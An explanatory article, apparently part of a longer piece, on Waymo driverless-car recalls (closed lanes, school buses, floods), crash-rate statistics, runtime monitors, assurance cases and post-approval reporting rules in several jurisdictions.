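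The correct priority is also unclear. A car about to hit a stationary vehicle might do less harm by swerving into an empty closed lane, so an absolute ban on entering closed lanes is too strict. A better rule might allow entry only to avoid a worse collision, and require the car to slow down immediately afterwards. Engineers would then have to define "worse" when people may be working in the closed lane.

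Fifteen of the 24 events happened on three days, when several cars made the same kind of mistake. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so if one misreads a set of cones, others may too. Another check would be for the first car to report its entry and for Waymo to immediately close that stretch of road to its other cars. Doing this on those three days might have prevented up to 12 events, if each day's events happened at the same place and far enough apart in time for the closure to take effect.

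A monitor for the whole fleet would therefore be useful even if it could not prevent the first entry into a closure. It would need to detect that a car was already inside one, for example from cones on the wrong side, nearby workers, or normal traffic on the far side of the cones. Passengers and remote staff could also report this.

### School buses and an update that changed an old feature

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on before the arm went back in.

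Waymo's software had long been designed to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The failure arose when this feature interacted with a change, in the release of 20 August 2025, to how the software predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road.

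A requirement that rules this out is easy to write. Let p W q mean that p holds until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The requirement is then

□((stopped ∧ arm out) → (stopped W arm in))

Model checking could have found the fault before release if the car's priorities were explicit rules. The checker would only have to combine the conditions "arm out" and "car is obstructing a bus". With a learned planner, the best chance of finding it would have been to rerun every school bus scenario after the change, with simulated buses and traffic varied enough to trigger the new predictions.

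A monitor would have needed the car's speed and the state of the bus's lights and stop arm. The cars had begun to yield before they drove on, so they had probably recognised the bus correctly. A monitor could then have rejected any trajectory that moved the car while the arm was out. The main drawback is that if the perception software failed to detect the arm going back in, the car would block the road until someone intervened.

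Waymo's checks in service caught the fault, but slowly. Its field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company began sending out a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

School officials had already complained that Waymo's updates were not working, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the investigation covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA observed that most known incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

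That observation justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost twelve months passed between the fix and the query. If there had been ten incidents a month before the fix and two a month after it, there would be about 20 before and 23 after, so most incidents would follow the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, which Waymo could calculate from its logs. Even a large improvement might not be good enough, since each violation may involve a child in the road.

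### Floods and police officers

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed without stopping. A runtime monitor could therefore have used that detection to trigger a stop. Deciding when to trigger one is harder, because a camera shows the surface of the water but not its depth, and a car that stops on a fast road for every puddle could cause a crash.

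Waymo's first response, completed by 20 April, was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps. Like the withdrawal from freeways, this narrows the operational design domain. A company can impose such a restriction within hours, and the restriction needs little new evidence that the car can handle the situation, unlike a change to the driving software. It works only if the company can predict where and when the dangerous situation will occur.

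It would be a poor remedy for the fault with police officers, because they can start directing traffic at any junction without warning. A monitor would have to recognise an officer's signals and distinguish the officer from a pedestrian waving at a friend. Both tasks depend on learned perception, so tests with actors in different uniforms, positions and lighting are probably the best way to find such faults before release.

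### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its list of recalls. The company says its cars are involved in serious crashes 95% less often than human drivers, a figure that Rivers links to a September 2026 announcement. In its published comparisons, Waymo has counted crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, divided the count by its driverless miles, and compared the rate with an estimate for human drivers in the areas where it operates.

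This method measures harm in actual traffic, and comparing similar areas is fairer than using a national average that includes rural roads.

The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's because people do not report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, but they are rarer, which makes the percentage reduction less precise. For example, if Waymo's cars had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, the reduction would be 95%. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 99%, and even 82% would be a big improvement.

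Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's fleet has driven roughly 200 million miles. At the American fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance. A fleet just as dangerous would still have an 11% chance of causing none.

The crash record also combines many software versions and types of road. A low crash rate on city streets would not show that the cars were safe beside a freeway construction crew. Waymo reported no collisions from the November closed-lane events or the original school bus fault, so they barely affect the comparison. But a few dozen events without a collision are weak evidence that such events are harmless. If one closed-lane entry in a hundred killed a worker, there would still be a 79% chance of no deaths in 24 entries.

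The crash record still matters to the freeway ban. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, keeping them off could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will ride with human drivers instead. A separate comparison for freeways, including miles driven and construction zones passed, would help settle this. Until one exists, the DMV has good reason to give more weight to a known fault that Waymo has tried to fix more than once than to the overall crash record.

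### What an update does to earlier evidence

The school bus fault shows why engineers should check more than the part of the software they changed. They changed the prediction software, and the failure appeared in how the car yielded to buses. To find it, they would have had to identify every behaviour that used the predictions and recheck each one.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose tracking such links by adding machine-readable labels to an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a broad claim such as "the robot is safe" into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. A label can record the model used to prove a claim, the monitor that checks the claim's assumptions, or an estimate of the work needed to produce the evidence again.

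While the system runs, two kinds of monitor can reopen a claim. One reports that an assumption about the sensors or control software has failed. The other keeps a confidence score for the claim and reopens it when the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.

After an update or a persistent alert, engineers collect the monitor logs, the incident reports, the reopened claims and the changes to the models. An impact analysis then classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. The engineers prioritize the claims by the danger and the cost of new evidence, and choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each. Once they have the new evidence, they close the claim and adjust the monitor's thresholds.

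For Waymo, the claim could be "the car stays stopped for a school bus until the stop arm goes back in". If the claim's labels linked it to the prediction software, the August 2025 update would have made the claim uncertain before release. Without that link, the event on 22 September would have reopened it. The claim would have closed again after engineers validated the November fix, and reopened at the next violation.

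The framework is mostly a proposal so far. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time phase, for a nuclear inspection robot. Their software updates the assurance case automatically when results from the model checker PRISM change, but people still have to link the results from their other verification tool by hand. The approach works only if the links are complete. If nobody realises that the claim about yielding to buses depends on a certain prediction, an impact analysis will leave that claim marked as valid.

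New evidence about a rare situation can take a long time to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses takes about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. A fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day could reach that number in six days, but it would take two months if a cautious release covered only a tenth of the fleet. Frequent updates could restart the count before it finished.

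### Monitoring and reporting duties after approval

The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify for themselves that they meet the safety standards, so much of NHTSA's control over driverless cars comes after release. A manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect after determining that one exists. Waymo's board decided on the freeway recall on Monday 8 June, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) gives 12 June as the date of its report. That was 62 days after the first event in Phoenix, but it met the deadline because the five days started with the board's decision.

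NHTSA can also follow up on a recall's remedy. In the flood recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the permanent fix, which did not exist yet. In the recall query on school buses, it is examining whether a finished remedy worked.

A separate federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything does not normally trigger a report, so regulators may depend on complaints, videos, police or the company itself to learn about near misses. California's DMV has more direct power because it issues the permits that driverless cars need and can restrict those permits at once.

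European Union rules require a fully automated vehicle to be approved before it goes on sale. Afterwards, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. Besides crashes, these include a vehicle operating outside its operational design domain or failing to reach a safe stop when it needs to. Under such a rule, a company might have to report that a vehicle entered a closed lane, even if nobody was hurt, if the event counted as safety-critical or outside the domain.

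The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 impose similar duties, but they are too new to judge how well manufacturers and authorities apply them. The rules also do not specify a monitoring method, so a manufacturer could rely on crash statistics and complaints.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. It requires the government to monitor the general performance of these vehicles and publish regular reports. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 most of these duties had not yet been applied to a commercial fleet.
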